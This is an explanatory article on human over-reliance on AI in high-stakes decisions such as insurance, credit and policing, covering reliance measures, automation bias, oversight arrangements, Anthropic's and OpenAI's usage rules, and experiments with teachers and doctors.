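# Over-reliance on AI for high-stakes decisions and the limits of human oversight

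## What do over-reliance and human oversight mean?

Insurers, hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets care, credit, work or benefits, and they usually promise that a person checks the result. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output more often than its accuracy on the task justifies. Human oversight, the usual safeguard, means that a person monitors the system, judges its outputs and can change or stop them.

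In an invented case, an 84-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing home, and her insurer pays for the stay. The insurer runs an AI system that compares her records with those of earlier patients, predicts that she will be fit to go home on day 17, and recommends ending payment then. A doctor who works for the insurer opens the file, reads the recommendation and signs the letter that ends her care. Two days earlier, her nurse had noted that she still could not stand unaided.

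This is a high-stakes decision, meaning one that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, rights, money, livelihood or access to essential services. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, as distinct from the developer that built it. Because no letter goes out without a signature, the doctor is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each output before it takes effect. His approval doesn't by itself mean that he oversees the system. If the insurer's doctors sign nearly everything because they have no time to read the notes or no standing to refuse, the insurer has only nominal oversight, meaning review that exists on paper but seldom changes an outcome.

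Nobody can tell from the doctor's signature on one letter whether he over-relied on the AI, even if the patient falls the day she gets home.

### Who is more often right

The opposite failing is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right more often than one's own judgement. It can hurt the patient just as badly. If the system recommends three more weeks of care and a doctor with a worse record than the system cuts them to one, the patient loses two weeks of care because the doctor trusted himself too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". They used "abuse" for imposing automation without regard to the people it affects.

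Most experimenters use a simpler measure. They say a person over-relies each time they accept wrong advice and under-relies each time they reject correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed this research in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that its measures still differ from study to study. They also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. From 729 search results, they kept 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of those tested novices, so we know less about doctors and caseworkers than the amount of research suggests.

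*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper problem with counting accepted mistakes. In many experiments, a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet when researchers break down the lost performance, they often find that most of it came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following the AI too much and seems to call for the opposite remedy.

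Their way out is to look only at cases where the AI and the person, judging alone, disagree. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the final decision follows the AI:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then compare γ with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose if they had the same information and knew how often each side is right. A person above that level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies.

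Suppose, as an illustration, that the insurer's doctors, judging alone, disagree with the AI about 100 patients, and that the AI is right about 70 of them and the doctors about 30. If nothing in the files helps a doctor tell which patients are which, his best policy is to follow the AI every time and get 70 right. He is not over-relying on the AI, even though he accepts 30 wrong recommendations. A colleague who follows the AI for a random 60 of the patients gets only 54 right on average, so she is under-relying on it, even though she accepts about 18 wrong recommendations. If the doctors were right about 70 patients and the AI about 30, following the AI every time would be over-reliance.

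Suppose instead that a doctor who read the nurses' notes carefully could tell which 70 cases the AI gets right, and would follow it only in those. A doctor who follows it 70 times but picks the patients at random gets about 58 right. He accepts the AI's advice as often as he should, but in some of the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, and distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Showing doctors the AI's track record may reduce reliance loss by correcting a mistaken idea of how good the AI is, but it won't make them read the nurses' notes, which they need to do to tell the cases apart.

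Their framework also weights each error by how serious its consequences are. Someone has to set those weights, and an insurer worried about paying for an unnecessary week of care would set them differently from a patient worried about falling. The calculation also requires the judgement the doctor formed before seeing the recommendation, which an insurer never collects if it shows its doctors the recommendation first.

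### Automation bias

One reason people over-rely on AI is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. Both errors were familiar from aviation and other monitoring work long before modern AI.

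The doctor who signs the letter despite the nurse's note has acted on wrong advice. For the other error, suppose the insurer's system also flags patients who need a specialist but misses a man with an infected wound. Without the system, the doctor would have read the man's notes, but he takes the missing flag as a sign that all is well and moves on. Because there was no recommendation to question, this error is easy to overlook, even afterwards.

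The study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error in one experiment, which used drug-safety alerts like those in prescribing software. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a comparison group who had no alerts. They also acted on false alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. The same software could therefore help or harm considerably, depending on how often it was right, and a deployer would need both percentages to judge it well.

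Automation bias is a tendency in a person's thinking, whereas over-reliance is a pattern in what the person accepts from an AI. A doctor without this bias will still over-rely on the AI if his manager forbids him to disagree with it.

### Approving, watching, reviewing totals

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes three common arrangements for human oversight. A person can approve each decision ("in the loop"), monitor and step in on exceptions ("on the loop"), or set objectives and review aggregate performance ("over the loop").

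Approving each output gives the tightest control but takes the most time. In the book's invented example, a lender's reviewer sees about 300 AI proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each, enough to read a recommendation but hardly enough to check it against a case file. Under that pressure, reviewers start to rubber-stamp proposals. They can also miss patterns that appear only across files, such as a tendency to end care earlier for patients from one district.

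To save its doctors' time, the insurer could send every letter automatically after 24 hours unless a doctor stopped it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this gives the doctor a different kind of role. If a doctor who must sign each letter does nothing, no letters go out, but if he only has a veto, they all do. Monitoring takes less time per case but demands steady attention, which fades, especially when the system rarely fails or raises too many alarms. The doctor then misses anything the dashboard did not flag in time.

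Reviewing totals takes the least work per decision of the three, and is the only one that shows patterns across thousands of people. But it reveals harm to an individual late or never. Suppose the insurer's reviewers check a random 5% of letters after sending them, and the system goes wrong for 20 patients with a rare condition. On average the sample will include one of them, and more than a third of the time it will include none. Even a reviewer who finds one of these cases can only repair the damage and change the system for later patients.

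Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layering oversight arrangements according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision only when large sums or vulnerable people are involved. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide where one layer ends and the next begins, and their book lists unclear escalation paths as the way layered designs fail.

### Presence and real oversight

Baum and Laux conclude from the gate idea that the doctor who must sign is part of the process, and that his signature alone does not make him its overseer. An overseer must be prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene to reduce its risks. One person can hold both roles, but then he is checking work he took part in.

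The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself produce better outcomes. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. By this standard, the insurer would have to prove oversight by showing that its doctors' involvement left patients better off, not by producing signed letters.

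Outcomes take a long time to measure, so it helps to ask what a reviewer must have to improve them. Four conditions recur in this literature: information, competence, time and authority.

For information to support oversight, the relevant signs must be available to the overseer, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). A nurse's note in a separate database is unavailable to the overseer, and even one in the right file may go unnoticed if it is on page 40. Competence covers both the subject and the machine. The EDPS observes that only someone with expertise in radiology may be able to challenge a system that reads scans, and it wants training to include examples of the system's errors.

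How much time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS compares checking that a picture shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether it shows a driving offence, which takes longer. The insurer's doctor faces a question closer to the second. Reviewers also need to be able to use their authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

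A reviewer can have the competence, information, time and authority to change a decision and still approve everything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore also asks for "fitting intentions". It cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to claim back supposed overpayments. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded the number of debt notices. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone who has the competence, information, time and authority to change the decision, and who uses them.

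### When advice decides

All of this can still apply when a deployer's AI only recommends. At the insurer, a doctor decides when to end care, but by the time he opens the file, the software has already chosen which data matter, compared the woman with other patients and turned the result into a date. The EDPS argues that if he accepts the date mainly because the system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Data protection law treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, and has its own tests for such decisions.

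A doctor also risks more by wrongly overruling the system than by wrongly agreeing with it, because he has to explain why he overruled it but can defend agreeing by pointing out that the system made the same mistake. His judgement may not be independent of the system either. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has formed over long use of a warning system, and who relies on that sense even when overriding it.

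A rough test is to imagine that the AI had made the opposite recommendation for the same patient. If the doctor would then have signed the opposite letter, the AI made the decision. One close case proves little, since a good prediction may properly decide it, but the same result across hundreds of cases would be strong evidence that the AI was making the decisions.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, began using a tool called HART that graded suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its recommendation in 95% of cases.

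The 95% acceptance rate does not show whether officers oversee VioGén well. If VioGén were right 95% of the time and officers changed exactly the cases it got wrong, their oversight would be excellent. But the rate would be the same if they overrode 5% of cases at random. Judging their oversight would require checking the overridden cases and a sample of the accepted ones. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says deployers should presume that the system is deciding and design their oversight accordingly. The insurer would have to plan its checks as if the software sent the letters itself.

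## Which decisions do organisations hold back from AI, and why?

A deployer can withhold some decisions from its software so that the software doesn't end up making them in practice. The company that built the AI usually sets conditions on its use too. If the insurer built its care-review system on Anthropic's AI model Claude, or on a model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, it would have to follow that company's rules.

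### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, sets extra requirements for AI recommendations in eleven "High-risk Areas": legal advice, medical diagnosis and treatment, personal investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and professional credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and the outcome of civil, administrative and immigration cases. These areas include some fairly ordinary decisions, such as setting a worker's shifts or lowering an existing credit limit.

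In all eleven, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before the customer acts on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. Anthropic sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't list what the reviewer must see, so the insurer's doctor could meet the requirements on qualifications and still have no time to read the nurse's notes.

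The customer must also clearly tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but doesn't have to name Claude. The woman with the broken hip would learn that AI had played a part in ending her care, which might prompt her to ask questions, but the customer wouldn't have to tell her what the system predicted or how to appeal.

Anthropic's list of high-risk uses has changed several times. The company said in *Updating our Usage Policy* that it added the first rules for these uses because some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. In *Usage policy update* (2025), it said the rules applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current version applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites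 aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the list.

The rules exempt some work that is close to a decision. Customers may have Claude draft, research or summarise material internally, apply a fixed formula that leaves it no judgement about the individual, or carry out a decision that a person has already made. Most of these exemptions are sensible, since a rule that covered every summary would cover nearly all office work. But suppose the insurer asks Claude only to condense 300 pages of notes into one, and a doctor decides from that page. If the summary omits the nurse's remark that the patient cannot stand, it may determine the outcome as surely as a recommendation would, yet the rules don't require anyone to check it against the file.

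### Machines that can injure, and criminal justice

Anthropic has different rules for machines because nobody can approve each movement of a robot arm. The rules apply to hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as a road vehicle, a factory press, a device that doses a patient, a laser, a fire-suppression system or equipment that runs a chemical process. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.

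The remaining requirement is that the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose. If Claude told an infusion pump to deliver 50 millilitres an hour and the pump had a fixed ceiling of 10, the patient would get 10, even if the nurse had looked away. Because the limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention, it is better protection than a stop button alone when a person is supervising a machine that rarely fails. It can't catch a dose that is below the ceiling but wrong for the patient.

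Anthropic goes further in criminal justice and forbids customers to use Claude to "make or suggest" decisions. The ban covers decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute or sentence someone, and to grant or revoke early release. Because even a suggestion breaks the rule, having a person review Claude's output doesn't make the use permissible. Durham's HART tool, which only graded suspects' risk, would have broken the rule had it run on Claude. Courts and police may use Claude for legal research and analysis.

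Severity alone cannot explain why AI is banned in criminal justice but allowed in asylum cases with a human reviewer. A wrongful refusal of asylum can lead to someone's death, while a decision to investigate may come to nothing. A partial justification is that police and courts can take away someone's liberty by force, and that a risk score can shape a case long before a judge sees it. It is only partial because immigration authorities also detain people.

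### Paying a claim and refusing one

Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for four kinds of decision that are "wholly favorable" to the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. If a hospital asks for 30 days of care and the system recommends 17, a person must review the recommendation, even if the insurer calls it an approval.

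One reason to treat approvals and refusals differently is that mistaken ones harm different people. An insurer that wrongly pays a claim loses its own money, so it has a motive to find the mistake, and it has the records to do so. If it wrongly refuses a claim, the patient bears the loss and the insurer's accounts show a saving. Wrong refusals are also harder to learn from. A bank can see which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If it checks its system only against the loans it made, it may go on refusing good applicants for years.

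The size of the harm matters too. In an invented example, 3% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those errors and adds none (though real reviewers do add some), and each review costs $15. If a wrong payment costs $400, reviewing an approval saves 0.03 × 0.5 × $400, or $6 on average, which is less than the review costs. If a wrong refusal does $8,000 of harm to a patient, reviewing a refusal saves $120 on average. Reviewing refusals can therefore be worthwhile when reviewing approvals is not, even if the system is equally accurate on both. An insurer might not choose this arrangement unprompted, because if it counts only its own losses, it ignores the $8,000 and reviewing refusals looks like a waste of money.

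Another drawback of review is that people whose requests will be approved have to wait. For example, a patient whose surgeon has ordered an operation gains nothing from waiting a week for a reviewer to approve it.

Favourable decisions can still do harm. Other policyholders and taxpayers pay for wrong approvals, and a fraudster who finds a gap in an automatic system can use it many times before an audit. Anthropic doesn't explain why its four cases leave out credit, housing and jobs, but there are good reasons to exclude them. A loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank, and offering a flat or a job to one applicant usually means refusing another.

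Automatic approval may also change how reviewers read the remaining files. If the software pays every claim that meets its criteria, a doctor sees only the rest and may start each one expecting to refuse it. Automation bias would then most affect the patients whom the review should protect. An insurer could reduce that risk by mixing in some claims that the software would have approved, without telling the doctor which they are.

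### OpenAI's rule on actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any step, such as a decision, a payment or a filed form, that has a real effect on someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, or on something of similar weight. OpenAI lists twelve example areas. Most overlap with Anthropic's, but the list also includes critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

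The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions". Wider wording that also covers actions matters for AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own. Suppose a manager decides to dismiss a worker and tells an agent to handle the paperwork. The agent stops the worker's pay and cancels her health insurance, but enters a date one month too early. Anthropic exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Under OpenAI's wider wording, cancelling the insurance is itself a step that materially affects her, so someone should have reviewed it. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) had already moved in this direction for one product by telling users not to automate actions such as stock trading.

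OpenAI's rule is also wider because it has no exemption for favourable outcomes. An insurer could let Claude pay claims without review, but to do the same with an OpenAI model it would have to argue that paying a claim is not "high-stakes". OpenAI is much less specific about the reviewer, requiring "human review" without stating what the reviewer must know or be able to change. A separate rule requires the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional when a customer builds tools that give others tailored advice that legally requires a licence. The rule on high-stakes actions does not require anyone to tell the person affected that AI played a part.

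OpenAI allows AI decisions in police work only with its prior approval, whereas Anthropic bans them outright. OpenAI does forbid using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime.

Both companies let the customer decide most of the conditions that make a review meaningful. The insurer decides how many files a doctor gets each day, whether he forms his own view before seeing the recommendation, and what happens to his career if he often disagrees with it. The insurer also initially decides whether a task falls under the rules. The developer may detect from the material passing through its system that a customer is deciding insurance claims, but it can't see whether a doctor opened the nurse's notes.

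### Grounds for withholding a decision

A deployer can't simply adopt a developer's list, because many of the deployer's decisions aren't on any such list and those that are may need different safeguards. The deployer therefore needs to know why a decision belongs on a list.

The obvious reasons to hold a decision back from AI are that a mistake could be severe or hard to reverse. Some severe mistakes are reversible. A bank that freezes the wrong account may leave a family without food money for a weekend, but it can lift the freeze. A hospital that wrongly takes a patient off a transplant list may be unable to repair the mistake a month later. When mistakes are reversible, a deployer can let the system act and correct them afterwards, if someone notices in time.

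That proviso adds two more grounds, which are whether errors come to light and whether the person affected can contest them. A customer whose parcel goes to the wrong town soon complains, but a job applicant screened out by software that misread her CV gets a standard rejection email and can't know about the mistake. Even someone who suspects an error needs to know the reason for the decision and have the time and health to fight it. A right of appeal therefore protects a company with lawyers better than it protects an 84-year-old who has just gone home with a broken hip, and an organisation that relies on appeals to find its errors will hear mostly from people who are able to appeal.

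Using one AI system for many decisions adds a different danger, because a single flaw can affect many people. Imagine a benefits office that handles 10,000 claims a year and gets 2% wrong. If 50 caseworkers make those 200 mistakes independently, the mistakes fall on all sorts of claimants, and someone who asks a second caseworker to look has a good chance of a better answer. If one AI system makes the 200 mistakes, they may all come from the same flaw and fall on, say, people with irregular earnings. Asking the system again produces the same answer. But the office can correct that flaw once for everybody, which it can't do with 50 caseworkers. The case for withholding decisions from AI is therefore strongest when nobody is looking for such patterns.

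Some decisions stay with a person because the law requires a named person to make them, as it commonly does with judges and, for some decisions, doctors. Better software doesn't remove that requirement. People may reasonably want someone who can explain the decision, answer for it and lose a licence over it, even where a machine would be right more often.

Other decisions have no correct answer. A hospital with one liver and two patients must weigh the sicker patient's need against the other's chance of living longer with it. A company cutting jobs must weigh performance against long service. AI can estimate the consequences of each choice, but even accurate estimates don't establish which consequences matter more. The idea of over-reliance also stops applying, because there is no agreed answer against which to measure the AI's accuracy. This is a reason for people to set the priorities,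 but not necessarily to apply them by hand in every case. Once a hospital's board has published a rule for allocating organs, software may apply it more consistently than tired doctors do.

The reasons for holding decisions back from AI call for different safeguards, and having a person approve each output suits only some of them. To catch a flaw that affects 200 people, someone has to compare outcomes across groups. The deployer has to search for hidden errors, for instance by having an expert decide a random sample of refused cases from scratch. If a step can't be undone, a delay before it takes effect may help more than a second approval.

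The table applies the seven grounds to four decisions. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and local law or unusual facts would change some of them.

| Ground | Sorting complaints | Approving a claim | Denying a claim | Dismissing an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low, unless an urgent complaint lands in a slow queue | Low for the claimant; the insurer may overpay | High if care depends on the money | High: income, and sometimes health cover or a visa |
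| Reversibility | Staff can re-route the complaint | The insurer can try to recover the money | Later payment can't restore missed care | Reinstatement is slow and may not repair the damage |
| Whether errors come to light | Usually, when the wrong team opens it | Often, through the insurer's audits | Mostly when the claimant complains | The employee sees the result but perhaps not the reason |
| Chance to contest | Good: the customer can write again | Seldom needed | Weak for someone ill or short of money | Real in many countries, but slow and costly |
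| One flaw repeated | Delays for one group, such as people writing in a second language | Repeated fraud through the same gap | Refusals for one group of patients | One unfair performance measure at every site |
| Legal duty on a person | Rare | Rare | In some places, a clinician must decide | The employer must often justify the dismissal |
| Choice of value | Small: what counts as urgent | Small if the terms are clear | What care counts as necessary | What is fair to someone ill or long-serving |
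| Reasonable arrangement | AI sorts; staff sample every queue | AI pays; staff audit afterwards | A qualified person decides before any letter goes out | A manager decides; AI at most gathers the records |

Using AI to sort complaints is usually harmless. But if the complaints come from hospital patients and their order determines who sees a doctor first, the AI is setting priority for care, which is one of Anthropic's high-risk areas. The deployer has to look at how the output affects people, whatever the organisation calls the task.

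The reasons for holding decisions back from AI support a stricter rule on dismissal than Anthropic's, which allows Claude to recommend that an employer dismiss someone if a qualified person reviews the recommendation. A manager who reads "terminate" at the top of a file may find it hard to judge the rest without being influenced by it. However, managers have their own prejudices, and withholding a good system can harm people, so the stricter rule also needs testing.

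### The use of force

All of these reasons apply to a decision to kill. Nobody can reverse it, and the person killed can't contest it. The attacker may never learn that the target was a civilian, and a flaw in the software could repeat the mistake across a whole campaign. The law of war places duties on commanders, who must also judge how much harm to civilians a military aim can justify.

Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, unless people have given suitable authorisation and set the limits within which the weapon operates. People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but they need not approve every strike or other action the system takes. OpenAI doesn't rule out targeting work, but it promises closer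 scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of it.

OpenAI's principles could allow a commander to send out a drone that chooses and destroys radar vehicles within a ten-kilometre square for two hours, if the commander understood the system and set the limits with care. One argument for such autonomy is that a person facing a volley of incoming missiles has only seconds to respond, so requiring approval for each shot would produce only nominal oversight. This argument is weaker for the drone, because a radar vehicle may park beside a school forty minutes after launch, and the commander would have approved strikes on radar vehicles in general without considering the children there. Limits fixed in advance work best where the surroundings are unlikely to change, such as on the open sea.

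OpenAI recognises that human oversight can be nominal. It wants human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and names three ways it can fail: reviewers defer to the system, lack the capacity to assess its output, or can't understand it well enough to intervene. This is more than its general usage policy requires of a human reviewer in insurance or housing. But the military principles are less strict in one respect, because they allow people to exercise their judgement before the individual targets are known, whereas the general policy forbids automating a high-stakes action without human review.

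Anthropic's general policy bars customers from using Claude to develop or operate software for targeting, fire control or engagement, but the company may agree different restrictions with some government customers. It signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its agreement with the department led to a dispute that is still in the courts.

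Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

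Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and it got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a national-security risk.

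On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

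These lawsuits concern the government's power over its suppliers, so even a final ruling may not settle how much human judgement the use of a weapon requires. The underlying disagreement is over who should decide that. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which would leave the limits to legislators, courts and the military. OpenAI also writes that decisions about the use of force belong to governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law, although it keeps some limits of its own. That argument is persuasive because nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI. But the law may permit a use for which the technology isn't yet reliable enough, and a developer may know more about its model's failures than the officers who buy it. That gives the developer a good reason to refuse some uses of its product, but not to set policy for the whole military, which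 can turn to another supplier.

### Whom the lists protect

A sceptic could read these rules as protection for the developers. If the insurer's doctor signs a bad letter, Anthropic can point out that its policy made a qualified person responsible, and OpenAI can point out that its policy required human review. FindLaw, a legal information site, suggested that OpenAI's October 2025 rules might let its products answer legal questions with "a figurative nudge and a wink" while the policy told people to have a lawyer check the answers. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, finds that both developers' rules align closely with new state laws, such as one in Illinois that allows AI in therapy only if a licensed professional delivers the therapy. It also notes recent lawsuits over chatbots that people used for companionship or therapeutic support.

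Much of the evidence fits either motive, protecting people or avoiding lawsuits. The lists include licensed professions, where bad advice does serious harm and where people sue. Exempting favourable decisions from review spares patients a delay, and those decisions are also the least likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Other parts are harder to explain as attempts to avoid blame. A company that only wanted to shift responsibility would have little reason to insist on a dose limit that works when its own model fails, or to make customers disclose their use of AI to the people most likely to complain about it. Anthropic's refusal in February risked losing it a large customer and involving it in years of litigation. It may have expected the refusal to help its reputation, but a wish to limit liability doesn't explain the choice well.

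The objection is stronger about enforcement than about motives. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend customers who break its rules, and OpenAI can also withdraw access. But neither company's general policy requires customers to report how often reviewers change a recommendation, or to get an independent check of a sample of refusals. The patient has no contract with the developer, and neither policy gives her a way to make the insurer reconsider. Anthropic would probably not find out if a doctor broke its requirement of meaningful review by approving every letter unread.

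## Do human reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

Even a doctor who reads every file before signing may miss the AI's errors. In experiments, reviewers usually catch some mistakes but miss many others, and people given wrong advice often do worse than people given none. There is also evidence that people ignore advice they should have taken. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the AI's mistakes so that they would know the right answer, and how they planted them limits how much an insurer or a hospital can learn from the results.

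### Teachers and the harsh mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each received a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of its five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

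The outcome measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one in either direction:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1. The average gap was 1.39 when the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague. It was 0.30 points (22%) larger when the mark supposedly came from AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers.

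The AI label lowered the student's score by about a third of a mark. That is modest compared with how much of the error teachers left uncorrected under either label. Accepting the harsh mark outright would have meant a gap of 3, so on average teachers left roughly half of the error in place, although they had the checklist in front of them, and even when they thought a colleague had made the error.

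For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.93 under a colleague's name and 1.81 under the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Teachers treated the AI about the same as a colleague, but they left more of the lenient error uncorrected than of the harsh one, so this result doesn't show that they are good at catching an AI's generous errors. The lenient estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger, so on its own it can't rule out an effect as big as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient.

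Nobody has shown that insurance doctors respond to AI in the same way as Greek teachers. If they do, they will defer to it most readily when it is too strict, such as when it ends care too early for the woman with the broken hip.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the extra gap on harsh marks. This explanation is shaky because they asked about ability only after the teachers had marked the work, so some may have rated the AI highly to justify having agreed with it. A second problem is that the teachers, on average, rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain their deference either, since on average they were slightly unwilling to let it grade at all.

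Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The effect was clear in those groups and uncertain among the other teachers. But the researchers advise caution, and the margins of error overlap for some of the comparisons, including the one by age, so this evidence doesn't justify a school picking its reviewers by age.

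The checklist makes the result more worrying, because the teachers only had to add up the right answers, not find the error. But the experiment may make teachers look worse than they are. Each marked one exercise by an invented student in an online survey, and nobody would complain to them about the mark.

### Doctors who saw how their patients fared

A teacher in that experiment never found out whether the mark was fair, whereas the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) could learn from results. The study recruited 120 doctors online, excluded 15 who failed attention checks, and analysed the answers of the other 105, who had 13 years' experience on average. Each doctor decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive.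 After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

The AI's classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it at about 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

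Of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, the average doctor left 13 untreated, compared with three in the other group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so with real patients the false label would have led to about five fewer recoveries among those 30 people.

In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they got it, so the correct rating was 0. The doctors rated it at 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest.

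A typical doctor treated about 23 of the 30 patients the AI had labeled "highly sensitive", and about 16 of them recovered, which looked like success. To find out that the drug was useless, she needed to compare them with untreated patients, but she had left only six or seven of that group untreated. By acting on the AI's label, she lost most of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. An insurer can lose such evidence on a much larger scale if it ends care on the predicted day for nearly everyone, because few patients will have stayed longer and had a recovery that could show the prediction was too early.

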